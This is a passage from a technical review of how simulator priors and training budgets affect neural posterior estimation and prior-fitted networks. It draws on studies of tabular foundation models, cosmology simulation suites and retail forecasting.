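The tails tested were Gaussian, exponential, linear and flat. A flat tail just makes the box bigger. All the networks are trained to approximate the same posterior, because the loss reweights the simulations to correct for how often the program drew them. To measure accuracy, a classifier is used to distinguish samples from the network's posterior from samples from a reference posterior. The score is the classifier's error rate, so 0.5 means the two are indistinguishable and 0 means they are completely different.

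The next table gives scores at a single test point near the edge of the box. The toy simulator has two parameters and returns them with added noise, and the cosmological simulator has four.

| Test | Plain box | Padded box, range over four tail shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Toy simulator, assumed prior extends past the box | 0.27 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Toy simulator, assumed prior ends at the box | 0.36 | 0.38–0.42 |
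| Cosmology | 0.31 | 0.42–0.46 |

Padding helped in all three tests, while adding simulations inside the plain box made little difference. In a four-parameter version of the first test, the plain-box network was almost as inaccurate near the edge with 10,000 simulations as with 500, whereas the padded networks scored above 0.42 at every budget. Making the network eight times wider didn't fix the inaccuracy there either.

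This suggests that most of the error near the edge comes from the limits of the box, not from too few simulations within it. In the first test, the reference posterior for one parameter has a mean of 1.09, although the box ends at 1. Reweighting cannot replace simulations that were never run outside the box, so a network trained on the plain box can at best learn this posterior cut off at 1. The network's answer was 0.78, close to the mean of the cut-off posterior, which a quick calculation puts at 0.79. In the cosmology test, too, the reference estimate of matter density was 0.376, just beyond the box's limit of 0.37.

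The second test measures network error more cleanly because its reference posterior lies entirely inside the box. The gain was smaller in this test, though a grid of 100 test points showed the same pattern. The gain is also hard to explain, since the reweighted loss should give no weight to simulations outside the box.

Dilution reduced the benefit of padding when Tirapongprasert and Ho raised the number of parameters and kept the budget at 3,000 simulations. With four parameters, the padded networks did better everywhere, even with 59% of the simulations outside the box. With eight, they still did better near the edge but began to lose accuracy in the interior, and with twelve they had no advantage. The number of simulations inside the box can't fully explain this, because about 200 remained there in both the twelve-parameter test and the four-parameter test with a budget of 500, where padding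 worked well. However, 200 points cover a four-dimensional box much more densely than a twelve-dimensional one.

It is not settled when padding stops helping. An earlier version of the study, *Learning at the Edge* (Tirapongprasert and Ho, 2026), still found an advantage with 16 parameters. It recommends tails of 10–30% of the box width, but with four parameters, 30% would put 89% of the simulations outside the box. In the later experiments, the shape of moderately wide tails hardly mattered, but very wide tails needed to fall off smoothly. Using a much bigger box worked less well.

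### Small average errors can be large in rare environments

For an ideal predictor, an environment of weight $w$ costs at most $\log(1/w)$ in extra loss. Li and Teng calculate what happens when the predictor is only nearly ideal. Let $\eta$ be the amount by which its log loss, averaged over the simulator prior, exceeds the lowest possible value. They prove that

$$\text{extra loss in the environment} \;\le\; \frac{e}{e-1}\left(\log\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

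where the factor in front is about 1.6. The table leaves that factor out and uses $\eta = 0.01$ bits, a very small gap by most standards.

| Weight of the environment | Ideal term, $\log_2(1/w)$ | Approximation term, $\eta/w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 3.3 bits | 0.1 bits |
| 1/100 | 6.6 bits | 1 bit |
| 1/1000 | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| 1/10,000 | 13.3 bits | 100 bits |

The network's imperfection barely raises the limit at a weight of 1/10, but it doubles the limit at 1/1000 and accounts for most of it in rarer environments. This is because an environment's loss counts toward the average only in proportion to its weight $w$. An error of 10 bits in an environment of weight 1/1000 raises the average loss by only 0.01 bits, so training does little to remove it.

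Li and Teng show that the approximation term can't be improved by more than a constant factor. Their proof starts from an opening stretch of data that is very unlikely under the prior but certain in one environment. Suppose the opening has a probability of 1/1000 under the prior. A predictor could guess at random on the next ten yes-or-no outcomes after that opening and raise the average loss by at most 0.01 bits, even though all ten predictions would be worthless in that environment.

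The extra log loss averaged over the simulator prior, however, is only $\eta$, or 0.01 bits in this example. A network can therefore score very well on a test set drawn from the same prior as its training data and still fail badly in a rare environment. The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't show that trained networks usually fail this way.

Li and Teng also consider real data that come from only part of the prior. If that part has a total weight of $1/C$, the ideal term becomes $\log C$ and the approximation term becomes $C\eta$. Doubling all four cosmological ranges gives the original box a weight of 1/16, so for data from that box, the ideal term is 4 bits and the approximation term is 0.16 bits. With further widening, the ideal term grows slowly and the approximation term grows in proportion to the volume. In practice, $\eta$ would probably rise as well, because the same number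 of simulations would have to cover a larger volume.

### How many distinct cases

A program can also simulate fewer distinct cases and reuse them with fresh noise. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós and colleagues asked how many distinct cases a transformer needs to train on before it can solve new ones. Each case was a regression problem with eight unknown coefficients, and the network saw up to 16 noisy examples of it. The researchers drew a fixed set of problems from a normal distribution and generated 128 million training sequences from that set.

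They then increased the number of sequences per problem. With fewer than about 16,000 problems, this made the transformer worse at new ones, because it moved closer to the exact posterior for the training problems. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 problems, more sequences made it better at new problems. It eventually matched ridge regression, the optimal method for the whole normal distribution of problems, even though a predictor tied to the training problems would have had a lower training loss.

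Above the threshold, the network's deviation from its exact training posterior was useful because it in effect filled the gaps between the training problems.

The threshold rose about in proportion to the number of coefficients, reaching roughly 33,000 problems with 16 coefficients and 66,000 with 32, whereas the volume of possible problems grows exponentially. This is encouraging for broad simulation, but linear regression has an unusually simple rule to discover. A larger network can also need more distinct problems. Smaller transformers had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 problems, presumably because they have less room to memorise.

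Later work supports the trend but casts doubt on a sharp threshold. The model in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also requires more distinct tasks as the input dimension grows. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), transformers kept moving towards the memorised solution throughout training, even when they were trained on enough problems to do well on new ones. Raventós and colleagues had trained a small transformer four times longer than usual without seeing the threshold change, so it is unclear whether longer training would eventually lead to memorisation.

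With a fixed budget, more distinct cases mean fewer examples of each. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) describes an experiment that divided 1.2 million training prompts among 24 to 192 tasks, so the number of prompts per task fell from 50,000 to 6,250 as tasks were added. With more tasks, one type of learner became better at new tasks but worse at the training tasks, while the other mainly became better at new tasks. *Learning Moment Maps for Continuous-Time Markov Chains under Monte Carlo Noise* (2026) divides a budget between distinct parameter settings and repeated runs of each. The total number of simulations mattered most, but the division also appeared to affect the error.

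The range that training cases must cover doesn't necessarily grow with the number of cases needed. Goddard and colleagues trained transformers on regression problems drawn from a cap on a sphere and tested them on the opposite side. The transformers succeeded there only once the cap extended about 120 degrees from its centre, regardless of the number of coefficients.

### How closely PFNs match their own posterior

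Hülskamp and colleagues compared PFNs with slow sampling, found only a small gap, and split it into three parts. Estimation error comes from training on a finite number of datasets. Programs that train PFNs can usually generate new datasets easily, which reduces this error. Approximation error remains however many datasets are used, because even the best network of a given size can't represent the exact answer. Optimization error arises when training fails to find that best network.

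As theory predicts, estimation error fell roughly in proportion to one over the number of training datasets. To look for the other two kinds of error, Hülskamp and colleagues trained several networks that differed only in their random seeds and synthetic data, then compared their predictions on real tables. Beyond about 10,000 training datasets, more data helped little. For TabICLv2, a recent PFN design, the share of rows on which two networks chose different classes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Increasing the network from 1.5 to 9 million parameters reduced it from 7.5% to 5.9%. The same training recipe seems to produce slightly different predictors, and extra data doesn't make them agree.

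Most of the error came from a few inputs. In the comparison with slow sampling, the worst tenth of inputs accounted for 60–66% of the total error when the dataset had 64 rows, and for more than 80% when it had at least 1,024. These inputs lay near the boundary between classes, where a small change matters most.

Hülskamp and colleagues separated the network's error from uncertainty especially well by multiplying the input features by 1.5, 2 or 3, which made the values unusual for the network. The program draws the labelling rule independently of the features, so the exact method for this prior remained correct and the sampling method could still carry it out. With 64 or more rows, the network fell further behind the sampling method with each increase in the multiplier.

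The rarity of a dataset size in training explains only part of the error. At 4,096 rows, a network trained on fewer large datasets was about twice as far from the reference as one trained on more. But it was also further from the reference at 64 rows, a size that was more common in its training data.

### Telling the two costs apart

An interval's length alone doesn't show how much of it is real uncertainty and how much comes from imperfect training. With large datasets, Hülskamp and colleagues' classification networks were less confident than the exact posterior. In regression problems with little noise, their networks' estimates were less accurate than the reference and their predicted distributions were wider. This extra width comes from imperfect training. Networks can also predict distributions that are too narrow. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) reports that a standard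 method gave posteriors that were sometimes too narrow and sometimes too wide. A more cautious variant gave posteriors that were too wide on average, and approached the standard method as the number of simulations grew.

The exact posterior depends on the simulator, its prior and the real data, but not on the number of simulations or the size of the network. A modeller can therefore check for training error by keeping the prior fixed, adding simulations, enlarging the network and seeing whether the posterior changes. In *Robust Simulation-Based Inference in Cosmology with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), the posterior shrank as simulations were added and stopped changing at around 50,000. A user who had stopped at a much smaller number would have mistaken some of the training error for uncertainty about the universe. *Coverage is not enough* (2026) reports stable results for a one-parameter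 problem with only 600 to 1,000 simulations. It also cites evidence that many applications use too few simulations, and that adding more usually helps more than using a more complex network.

One result in *C3NN-SBI* (2026) was still limited by the number of simulations. Doubling that number made the cosmological constraints significantly tighter. However, the comparison also switched from learning the posterior to learning the probability of the data, so the extra simulations may not account for the whole improvement.

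More real data per case narrows the exact posterior, but a narrower posterior is harder for the network to reproduce. *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation* (2024) proves that for NPE to stay accurate, the number of simulations must grow faster than the number of observations, at a rate that depends on the dimension of the problem. Most applications use a few thousand simulations regardless of the problem. A simulation budget that is adequate for ten measurements may therefore be too small for a thousand.

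Another check is to train several networks independently. The exact posterior is the same for all of them, so any disagreement is error introduced by training. Averaging their predictions removes part of this error, and in Hülskamp and colleagues' experiments it improved a measure of predictive accuracy by 1.7–3.1%. But agreement doesn't show that the networks are accurate, because they may all share the same error.

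A result that has stopped changing isn't necessarily correct, either. The plain-box networks in *Don't Cut Corners* were stable from 500 to 10,000 simulations because the missing cases lay outside the box, and Hülskamp and colleagues' optimization error also persisted as the data grew. Where the exact answer is known, it is easy to calculate how much of the error better training could remove. For the instrument with an unknown offset, a prior of $\tau = 3$ and unlimited measurements, the lowest possible average squared error is 0.90. If a trained network has an error of 1.05 on fresh simulations, better training can remove at most 0.15. Reducing the remaining 0.90 would take new information, such as a reading from a second instrument.

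## Which kinds of simulated variety help on real data

With a limited budget, a modeller has to choose among wider parameter ranges, more kinds of mechanism, and realistic flaws such as missing values and noise. Predictors for tabular data offer the best comparison of these options, because researchers have trained networks on many different synthetic priors and tested them on the same real datasets.

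### Mechanisms and flaws on a fixed budget

*Shaping the Prior* changes only the synthetic prior. It trains each network, a small version of TabPFN called nanoTabPFN, on 40,000 tables and tests the networks on 52 real classification datasets, 21 from the TabArena benchmark and 31 from the OpenML-CC18 benchmark.

The basic prior uses one kind of mechanism per table, chosen from five that include neural networks, decision trees and time series. A hybrid prior combines several kinds within a table, so a decision tree might produce one column and a smooth random function the next. The program can then add flaws, such as missing values, skewed or heavy-tailed columns, measurement noise, outliers and wrong labels. It can also add *shift*, which makes the rows the network must predict differ from the labelled rows. For example, a column that predicts the answer well in the labelled rows may predict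 it poorly, or in the wrong direction, in the others.

The table gives the average ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a predictor ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Synthetic training tables | TabArena | OpenML-CC18 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| Basic, moderate flaws | 0.810 | 0.797 |
| Basic, strong flaws | 0.832 | 0.813 |
| Basic, shift | 0.801 | 0.781 |
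| Basic and hybrid | 0.832 | 0.831 |
| Basic and hybrid, strong flaws | 0.830 | 0.801 |
| Basic and hybrid, shift | 0.819 | 0.806 |
| All of these, from mild to hard | 0.819 | 0.825 |

Adding hybrid tables to the basic ones raised the score by about 0.04 on TabArena and 0.09 on OpenML-CC18. Adding strong flaws instead raised it by about 0.04 and 0.07. Varying the mechanism therefore helped slightly more than adding realistic flaws, but either change alone gave most of the available gain.

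The two gains were not additive. Once the mixture contained hybrid tables, strong flaws barely changed ROC-AUC on TabArena and lowered it by 0.03 on OpenML-CC18. Accuracy rose slightly on TabArena and fell on OpenML-CC18. These results suggest that mechanisms and flaws partly substitute for each other, although the paper concludes that they contribute independently. The paper reports no spread across repeated training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

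The paper attributes the combination's poor result to limited training. With only 40,000 tables, the network may not learn to handle both the most varied mechanisms and the strongest flaws. The paper predicts that the combination would perform best with more training but doesn't test this. Alternatively, strong flaws may hide too much of an already complicated pattern, in which case more tables would help less. The version that includes everything, which starts with mild flaws and gradually strengthens them, also fell short of the best simpler mixtures. The paper attributes this to limited training too, because the early steps went to easier tables.

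Other evidence suggests that 40,000 tables is very little training data. In the same study, networks trained on tables from two older generators, those of TabPFN and the similar model TabICL, scored only 0.58 and 0.64 on TabArena. Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models*, trained the same kind of small network on versions of these generators, but with 250,000 tables and 25 times as many training steps. Their networks scored about 0.85 and 0.87 on 16 TabArena datasets. The datasets and implementations differ somewhat between the studies, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

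A test of the networks' internal representations supports the same conclusion. On the Segment dataset, a simple classifier that read the network's last layer was 31% accurate when the network had been trained on the TabPFN generator and 55% accurate when it was untrained. The network had apparently learned little of use from the older generators by the time training stopped. Part of the benefit of varied mechanisms in *Shaping the Prior* may therefore be faster learning, and the benefit could shrink with longer training.

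### Choosing mechanisms for a mixture

In *MITRA*, Zhang, Maddix and colleagues (2025) propose three criteria for choosing which mechanisms to combine. They train a separate network on each candidate prior, then test every network on real tables and on synthetic tables from every prior.

- *Performance* is the network's score on real tables.
- *Diversity* is how hard the network finds new tables from its own prior. A low score means that the prior produces problems too varied to learn easily.
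- *Distinctiveness* is how hard a prior's tables are for networks trained on the priors already in the mixture.

The last two criteria, diversity and distinctiveness, can mislead on their own. If a prior assigned labels at random, the labels would be impossible to predict, so the prior would appear to meet both criteria even though a model would learn nothing from it. Measuring performance on real tables guards against this.

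Zhang and colleagues started with a causal prior similar to TabPFN's, which did best on real tables when each prior was used alone. They then added tree-based priors, most of which fit a tree model to random data and use its predictions as labels. The table shows the results of adding one tree-based prior at a time. The last column gives Elo ratings, which come from chess and summarise how often each predictor beats the others. The causal prior alone has a rating of 1,000, and a lead of 63 points corresponds to winning about 59% of comparisons.

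| Prior added | Causal network's ROC-AUC on its tables | Its own network's ROC-AUC on real tables | Elo of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.708 | 0.831 | 1,005 |
| Extra trees | 0.751 | 0.847 | 1,063 |
| Decision tree | 0.876 | 0.839 | 1,025 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.892 | 0.843 | 1,028 |
| Random forest without fitting | 0.960 | 0.849 | 1,058 |

All five additions helped, some only slightly. A prior's performance on real tables predicts its gain much better than its distinctiveness does, and ranks the five priors almost exactly in order of gain. Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of extra trees to its distinctiveness, since the causal network scored only 0.751 on extra-trees tables. But the most distinctive prior, the ordinary random forest, added almost nothing, while the least distinctive added nearly as much as extra trees, a difference within the margin of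 error. Five priors are a small sample, but they support testing each candidate on real data before adding it for the sake of variety.

Adding more mechanisms soon stopped helping. Adding gradient boosting to the mixture of causal and extra-tree tables raised its rating from 1,063 to 1,076, but each of the other three priors lowered it. The mixture of all six priors was rated 1,062. Tree-based priors always supplied half of the training tables, so each new one reduced the share supplied by the other tree-based priors. Zhang and colleagues still kept all six, partly because the full mixture did better when real datasets had fewer labelled rows.

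Türkmen and colleagues found a similar pattern. TabICL's neural-network mechanisms scored 0.864 alone, its tree mechanisms 0.836 alone, and a mixture of both 0.865. The mixture improved the average rank among 11 priors from 3.5 to 2.7, so it was more consistent across datasets but hardly better on average. Bynum and colleagues' causal predictor also kept its accuracy when it trained on three kinds of function. Mixing did little harm in either study, at least with two or three kinds.

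### Changing only the ranges

Few of these studies change the width of a prior without also changing its mechanisms. *Shaping the Prior* comes closest, in its step from moderate to strong flaws. Its flaw presets share the same settings, but the harder ones allow wider ranges for quantities such as the share of missing values and the heaviness of the tails. With the basic mechanisms, this step improved ROC-AUC, accuracy and a third score on both benchmarks. However, the ranges probably widen mainly towards more severe flaws, which also raises the average severity. The gain could therefore come from training on worse tables on average rather than from the wider ranges.

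Moving a simulated range towards the wrong values can lower performance on real data. Türkmen and colleagues varied the size of the synthetic tables and found that, with 200 rows, increasing the number of columns from 10 to 30 or 50 usually lowered performance on real data. The best size was 10 columns and 500 rows, whose ratio of columns to rows was also closest to that of the real datasets. The study did not try 30 or 50 columns with 500 rows, so the extra rows may have helped regardless of the ratio.

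The simulated range doesn't always have to include the real values, though. Zhang and colleagues trained their final network, Mitra, on tables with at most 16 columns and tested it on 137 real datasets, some with hundreds of columns. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.891, the same as for the second version of TabPFN, which had trained on tables with about ten times as many columns. TabPFN had a slightly better Elo rating. After further training on each real dataset, Mitra improved more than TabPFN, possibly because it still had to adapt to wider tables. A network can apparently learn a rule for combining columns that also works on wider tables than those it trained on.

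### Resemblance to real data

Another way to choose a prior is to check whether its tables look like real ones. Türkmen and colleagues tested this on nine synthetic priors and two built from real datasets. They described each prior's tables with 15 statistics, such as class balance, correlation between columns and tail heaviness, and measured the distances between priors.

A TabPFN-style prior based on random neural networks was one of the closest to real data, and the network trained on it had an average ROC-AUC of 0.852. A prior that labels rows by their nearest neighbours was among the least similar to real data, yet the network trained on it scored 0.846. Both networks did worse than those trained on the best synthetic priors, which scored about 0.865.

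Even real tables made mediocre training data. A network trained to predict each real dataset's usual target column scored 0.781, the lowest of all 11. Picking a random target column each time raised the score to 0.844. The two sets of training problems had similar statistics, so resemblance can't explain the difference. Türkmen and colleagues suggest that the number of different problems does, because their pool of real datasets was limited and a fixed target gives one problem per dataset, while random targets give many. This agrees with earlier evidence that a network needs enough distinct cases to learn a general rule.

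*Shaping the Prior* suggests that the kind of resemblance matters too. It compares its full prior with the newer version of TabICL's generator. Individual columns were more realistic in TabICL's data on all four real datasets used for comparison, while correlations between columns were more realistic in data from the paper's own prior. The network trained on the paper's prior did better on both benchmarks. A predictor uses the relations between columns, so it makes sense that they would matter more than the distribution of each column. But the priors also differed in many other ways, and two priors are too few to establish this.

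A distance over 15 statistics weights them equally, whether or not they affect prediction. It also reflects differences between programs. Türkmen and colleagues found that priors from the same software library often resembled each other more than priors with similar mechanisms from different libraries. Two priors described as "random neural networks" can have different ranges, noise and preprocessing, so when one published prior beats another, the difference in mechanism is only one possible reason.

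### What average scores leave out

None of these comparisons measures coverage. ROC-AUC depends only on the order in which a predictor ranks the rows, so it could stay the same if a network gave probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 where 0.6 and 0.4 would be justified. Accuracy wouldn't change either, so a prior that made the network badly overconfident could still have the best scores in the table.

Zhang and colleagues also report log loss, which does penalise overconfidence. It was 0.416 with the causal prior alone, 0.396 after they added extra trees and gradient boosting, and 0.403 with all six priors. This is some evidence that a moderate variety of mechanisms improves the predicted probabilities on real data, and that adding more variety doesn't improve them further. But log loss also falls when a network becomes more accurate, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better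 calibration.

The benchmarks also contain few deliberate shifts between the labelled rows and the rows to predict. In *Shaping the Prior*, adding shift to the basic and hybrid tables lowered every reported score. The paper argues that training on shifted tables would help on shifted real data. This is plausible but needs testing, and the shifts would have to be the right kind. In Dolgov's spacecraft experiment, for example, random changes to the images helped under diffuse light but had no clear effect under harsh light when the network's last stage was also trained.

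### Simulated galaxies

In cosmology, varying the parameters of one simulation code is roughly like widening the ranges, while adding another code adds mechanisms. In *Robust Field-level Likelihood-free Inference with Galaxies*, de Santi, Shao and colleagues (2023) trained networks to infer the density of matter from the positions and velocities of galaxies. They trained a separate network on simulations from each of three codes in the CAMELS collection, then tested each network on simulations from other codes.

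Only the network trained on simulations from the Astrid code inferred density well across codes. Its typical error was 0.043 on new Astrid simulations and between 0.015 and 0.047 on simulations from IllustrisTNG, SIMBA, Magneticum and SWIFT-EAGLE. Its stated uncertainties were roughly right, although the reported figures exclude one extreme error on Astrid and four on Magneticum. The network could not infer the clumpiness of matter with any useful precision.

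The Astrid simulations vary only six parameters. De Santi and colleagues also trained a network on a version of IllustrisTNG with 28 varied parameters, and it did not predict well on simulations from other codes. The likely reason for Astrid's advantage is that the number of galaxies per simulation ranges from about 30 to 5,000, a much wider range than in IllustrisTNG or SIMBA. Variety in a simulator's output may therefore matter more than the number of parameters varied. The comparison isn't clean, because Astrid also uses different physical recipes and because about a thousand simulations cover 28 parameters only sparsely.

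The choice of input also mattered. Giving the Astrid network each galaxy's stellar mass reduced its average relative error on Astrid from 11.8% to 9.6%. On other codes, the error rose to as much as 20.7%, and the stated uncertainties became much too small. The network had evidently learned something about stellar mass that was true only of Astrid.

### The CROCODILE test

In *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite*, Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (2026) created a new test using another code and an independent model of how exploding stars and black holes heat and move gas. They varied 26 parameters in the suite and used it to test a network trained on IllustrisTNG. They discuss the Astrid network but did not test it on CROCODILE, so the study does not show whether that network would have done better.

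The network comes from *Learning the Universe with the 2nd Generation of CAMELS* (2026), which varies 35 parameters of the IllustrisTNG model in boxes twice as wide as the original CAMELS boxes. The network uses galaxies' positions, their velocities along one direction and the number of galaxies. On new IllustrisTNG simulations, its typical error was 0.035 for matter density and 0.093 for clumpiness. Nagamine and colleagues applied it to 201 CROCODILE simulations without retraining.

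The table also gives the average ratio of the squared error to the variance the network predicted. This ratio should be close to 1, and a ratio of 25 means the predicted standard deviations are about five times too small.

| CROCODILE simulations | Error, density | Ratio, density | Error, clumpiness | Ratio, clumpiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 201 | 0.132 | 30 | 0.124 | 25 |
| The 155 within the training range of galaxy number | 0.053 | 4.6 | 0.107 | 22 |

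Over all 201 simulations, always answering with the average true value would have been about as accurate as the predictions, or more accurate, for both parameters. The ratios exclude the three most extreme cases for each parameter, and including them would worsen the ratios to 56 for density and 265 for clumpiness.

Most of the error in density came from 46 simulations with weak supernovae, high density and high clumpiness, which had more galaxies than any in the training set. Without them, the typical error was only 1.5 times as large as on IllustrisTNG, even though the network had not been trained on the physical recipes used. The stated uncertainties for density were still about half as large as they should have been.

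For clumpiness, however, the network remained badly overconfident even when the number of galaxies was within the training range. To investigate, Nagamine and colleagues changed one simulation setting, the number of star particles that each gas particle can form, while keeping the cosmology fixed. The number of galaxies rose from 5,100 to 9,200. The network's estimate of density fell slightly, from 0.34 to 0.31, but its estimate of clumpiness rose from 0.74 to 0.89, a rise of about 2.5 times its predicted uncertainty. The network had treated the extra galaxies as a sign of a clumpier universe, although they came only from the changed setting.

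The network did well in 27 simulations with CROCODILE's parameters at their standard values. Its average errors were small, and the ratios were 1.1 for density and 1.4 for clumpiness. Someone who tested only these simulations would have concluded that the network transferred well to the new code.

Varying 35 parameters of one code did not prepare the network for everything another code could produce. A training set with a wider range of galaxy numbers, whether from new parameters or a new code, would probably fix much of the error in density. It might not fix the overconfidence about clumpiness, because that would require simulations in which clumpiness and galaxy number vary independently. CROCODILE itself may be useful for training, since its simulations vary the efficiency of star formation enough to include IllustrisTNG's typical behaviour. Nagamine and colleagues have not yet trained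 a network on it and tested that network on other codes.

### Forecasting a retailer's deliveries

Most of the cosmology tests compare one simulator with another. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) instead tests a predictor on real outcomes at a large retailer. The retailer uses a computer program, called a policy, to decide how much of each product to order, and planners need to forecast the total volume of deliveries so that warehouses can handle it. When the retailer introduces a new policy, all its past data come from older ones.

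Their simulator replays recorded demand, prices and delivery times, and calculates the orders and stock that the new policy would produce. They varied the training data by drawing many random plans for warehouse capacity. Each plan produced a series of costs that discouraged the policy from ordering when space was short. A network then learned to forecast total deliveries from recent history and the planned costs. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on real data from earlier policies.

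They tested both networks on two past introductions of a new policy. Study 1 lasted a year and covered about 20,000 products, while Study 2 lasted three months and covered about 100,000. The table gives the average percentage error on real deliveries.

| Study and training data | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4–10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, simulated | 13.3 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
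| Study 1, real data from earlier policies | 15.0 | 14.8 | 15.2 | 16.0 |
| Study 2, simulated | 12.7 | 15.3 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| Study 2, real data from earlier policies | 25.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 25.2 |

Simulated training data gave lower errors at every horizon. In Study 1, the advantage was small compared with the statistical uncertainty of about 3 percentage points on each figure. In Study 2, simulated data cut the error by roughly half or more, perhaps because the new policy differed more from the earlier ones.

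The simulator's order quantities for individual products matched the real ones poorly, with an R² of 0.24. But when it used the actual demand, its total deliveries were within about 12–13% of the real total, and the network only had to predict the total. When Wang and colleagues instead forecast each product separately and added up the results, the errors of the simulator-trained forecasts rose to 16–20% in Study 2 but changed little in Study 1. A predictor may transfer worse when it relies on details that the simulator gets wrong, as the Astrid network did with stellar masses.

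This study can't show how much the random capacity plans contributed, because the simulated data came from the new policy and covered a wider range of costs, while the real data had neither advantage. Training on simulations of the new policy with only a narrow range of costs would separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues also report only the errors of single-number forecasts. A planner deciding how much spare warehouse space to keep would need to know how often deliveries exceed the forecast, and by how much.

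## How to choose simulator hyperparameters

Held-out error, the usual criterion for choosing settings in machine learning, is misleading for the width of a simulator prior if the held-out data come from the same simulator as the training data. Narrowing the prior makes the simulated problem easier, so the error always falls. In the Gaussian example, with one measurement per case, an ideal network's squared error on fresh simulations is 0.2 for $\tau = 0.5$, 0.5 for $\tau = 1$ and 0.9 for $\tau = 3$. A prior of width zero would give no error, because every simulated case would have the same answer. Log loss also favors narrower priors, for the same reason.

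Testing all three networks on one shared set of simulations doesn't help choose the prior's width, because the result depends on which prior the test cases come from. If they come from the widest prior, the errors are 5.80, 2.50 and 0.90, and the network trained on that prior has the lowest error. The network trained on the narrowest prior does best when the cases come from the narrowest prior instead.

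Simulated validation data can still rank networks trained on the same prior, but the ranking may not hold on real data. In *From Simulation to Experiment*, Díaz Moreno, Khalili and colleagues (2025) trained five network designs to recognise the state of quantum dots, tiny electronic devices that may become parts of quantum computers. The designs ranked almost the same on held-out simulated images as on images from 50 new simulated devices. On 756 measurements from real devices, the ranking changed substantially, and the best design in simulation was no longer the best. The new simulated devices came from the same prior as the training devices, so they were no better a guide to performance on real devices than the held-out images.

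### Without real data

Without real data, the ranges must come from earlier studies, physical limits and expert judgement. If an expert expects 95% of real values to lie within 4 units of the centre, a normal prior needs a standard deviation $\tau$ of about 2. Robotics researchers still mostly choose ranges this way, and the review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes the choice as still largely empirical.

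*Physical AI* (2026) points out that a range containing the right value does little good if the prior puts almost no probability near that value. Combinations of values matter too, because a program that draws a robot limb's mass and its resistance to rotation independently will simulate many limbs that nobody could build. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, recommends measuring the important quantities first, then varying them only over the remaining uncertainty, with plausible dependencies between them. Weighing the robot, for instance, shrinks the range for its mass to the error of the scales.

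A second simulator allows a more demanding test. The modeller trains one network on simulator A for each candidate prior width, then tests them all on labelled cases from simulator B. The narrowest prior no longer gets the best score automatically, because the test cases don't depend on the width of A's prior.

B should differ from A in the parts of A that the modeller trusts least, because testing on B can't reveal a fault that both simulators share, such as an error in the same friction formula. B's settings should vary as well. In the CROCODILE test, the network looked well calibrated at the standard settings but was badly overconfident over the whole suite. Once someone has picked a width by its score on B, that score is no longer an independent test. Networks trained on two CAMELS codes still failed on a third, so it makes sense to keep a third simulator, if one exists, for a final check.

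### Real data without known answers

Real measurements are often plentiful even when nobody knows the true values behind them, and they can help set the width. The simplest way to use them is a *prior predictive check*, in which the modeller runs the simulator on many draws from its prior and checks whether the simulated data cover the real data. Deistler and colleagues note that the same simulations can often be reused as training data, so the check adds little computation.

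Suppose the real measurements have a mean square of 5 around the centre of the prior, and the measurement error has variance 1. With $\tau = 0.5$, 95% of simulated measurements fall within 2.2 of the centre, but about a third of the real ones fall outside, so either the prior is too narrow or the simulator lacks something. With $\tau = 10$, the real measurements all lie well inside the simulated range, although 95% of them fall among the middle third of the simulated ones. Checking only for real data outside the simulated range will therefore detect priors that are too narrow but miss those that are too wide. The formal test described earlier, for data unlike the simulations, can also miss faults that leave the data looking ordinary.

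The same measurements can set the width directly. Each one is a true value plus an independent error, so the variances add:

$$\mathbb{E}[x^2] = \tau^2 + 1$$

A mean square of 5 gives $\tau^2 = 4$, so the fitted $\tau$ is 2, which is also the maximum-likelihood estimate. Statisticians call this approach *empirical Bayes* because it estimates the prior from the cases themselves.

The fit can be very uncertain. If true values and errors are both normal, the same mean square of 5 gives these 95% intervals for $\tau$:

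| Real cases | Fitted $\tau$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.97–5.4 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.6–2.6 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.85–2.16 |

Five cases barely narrow down the width, and the fit can be badly wrong. If the real width is 0.5, five measurements have a mean square below 1 about 45% of the time, and the best fit is then a width of zero. A network trained on that prior would give the same answer whatever the measurement.

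If the real width is 2, training at the low end of the interval for five cases is more harmful than training at the high end. Training with $\tau = 0.97$ raises the expected log loss after one measurement by 0.58 nats, whereas $\tau = 5.4$ raises it by 0.08. This asymmetry, discussed earlier for priors that are too wide or too narrow, is a reason not to train on the best fit alone.

*Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (Guo, Xu et al., 2026) compares two rules for a similar choice, how much a learning algorithm should explore its options. Both rules use a simulator fitted to a small dataset (25 observations in one experiment). The first picks the setting that does best in the single best-fitting simulator. The second refits the simulator to many resampled or re-simulated versions of the data and picks the setting with the best average performance. Exploring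 too little increases losses far more than exploring too much, and the second rule leads to more exploration and lower losses. In this setting the simulator has the right form and only the data are scarce, so the result doesn't cover simulators with missing mechanisms.

If several real widths are equally plausible, the normal prior with the lowest average log loss has a variance equal to the average of the squared widths. For plausible widths of 1, 2 and 5.4, that means training with $\tau = 3.4$, well above the best fit of 2.

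#### Fitting a prior through the network

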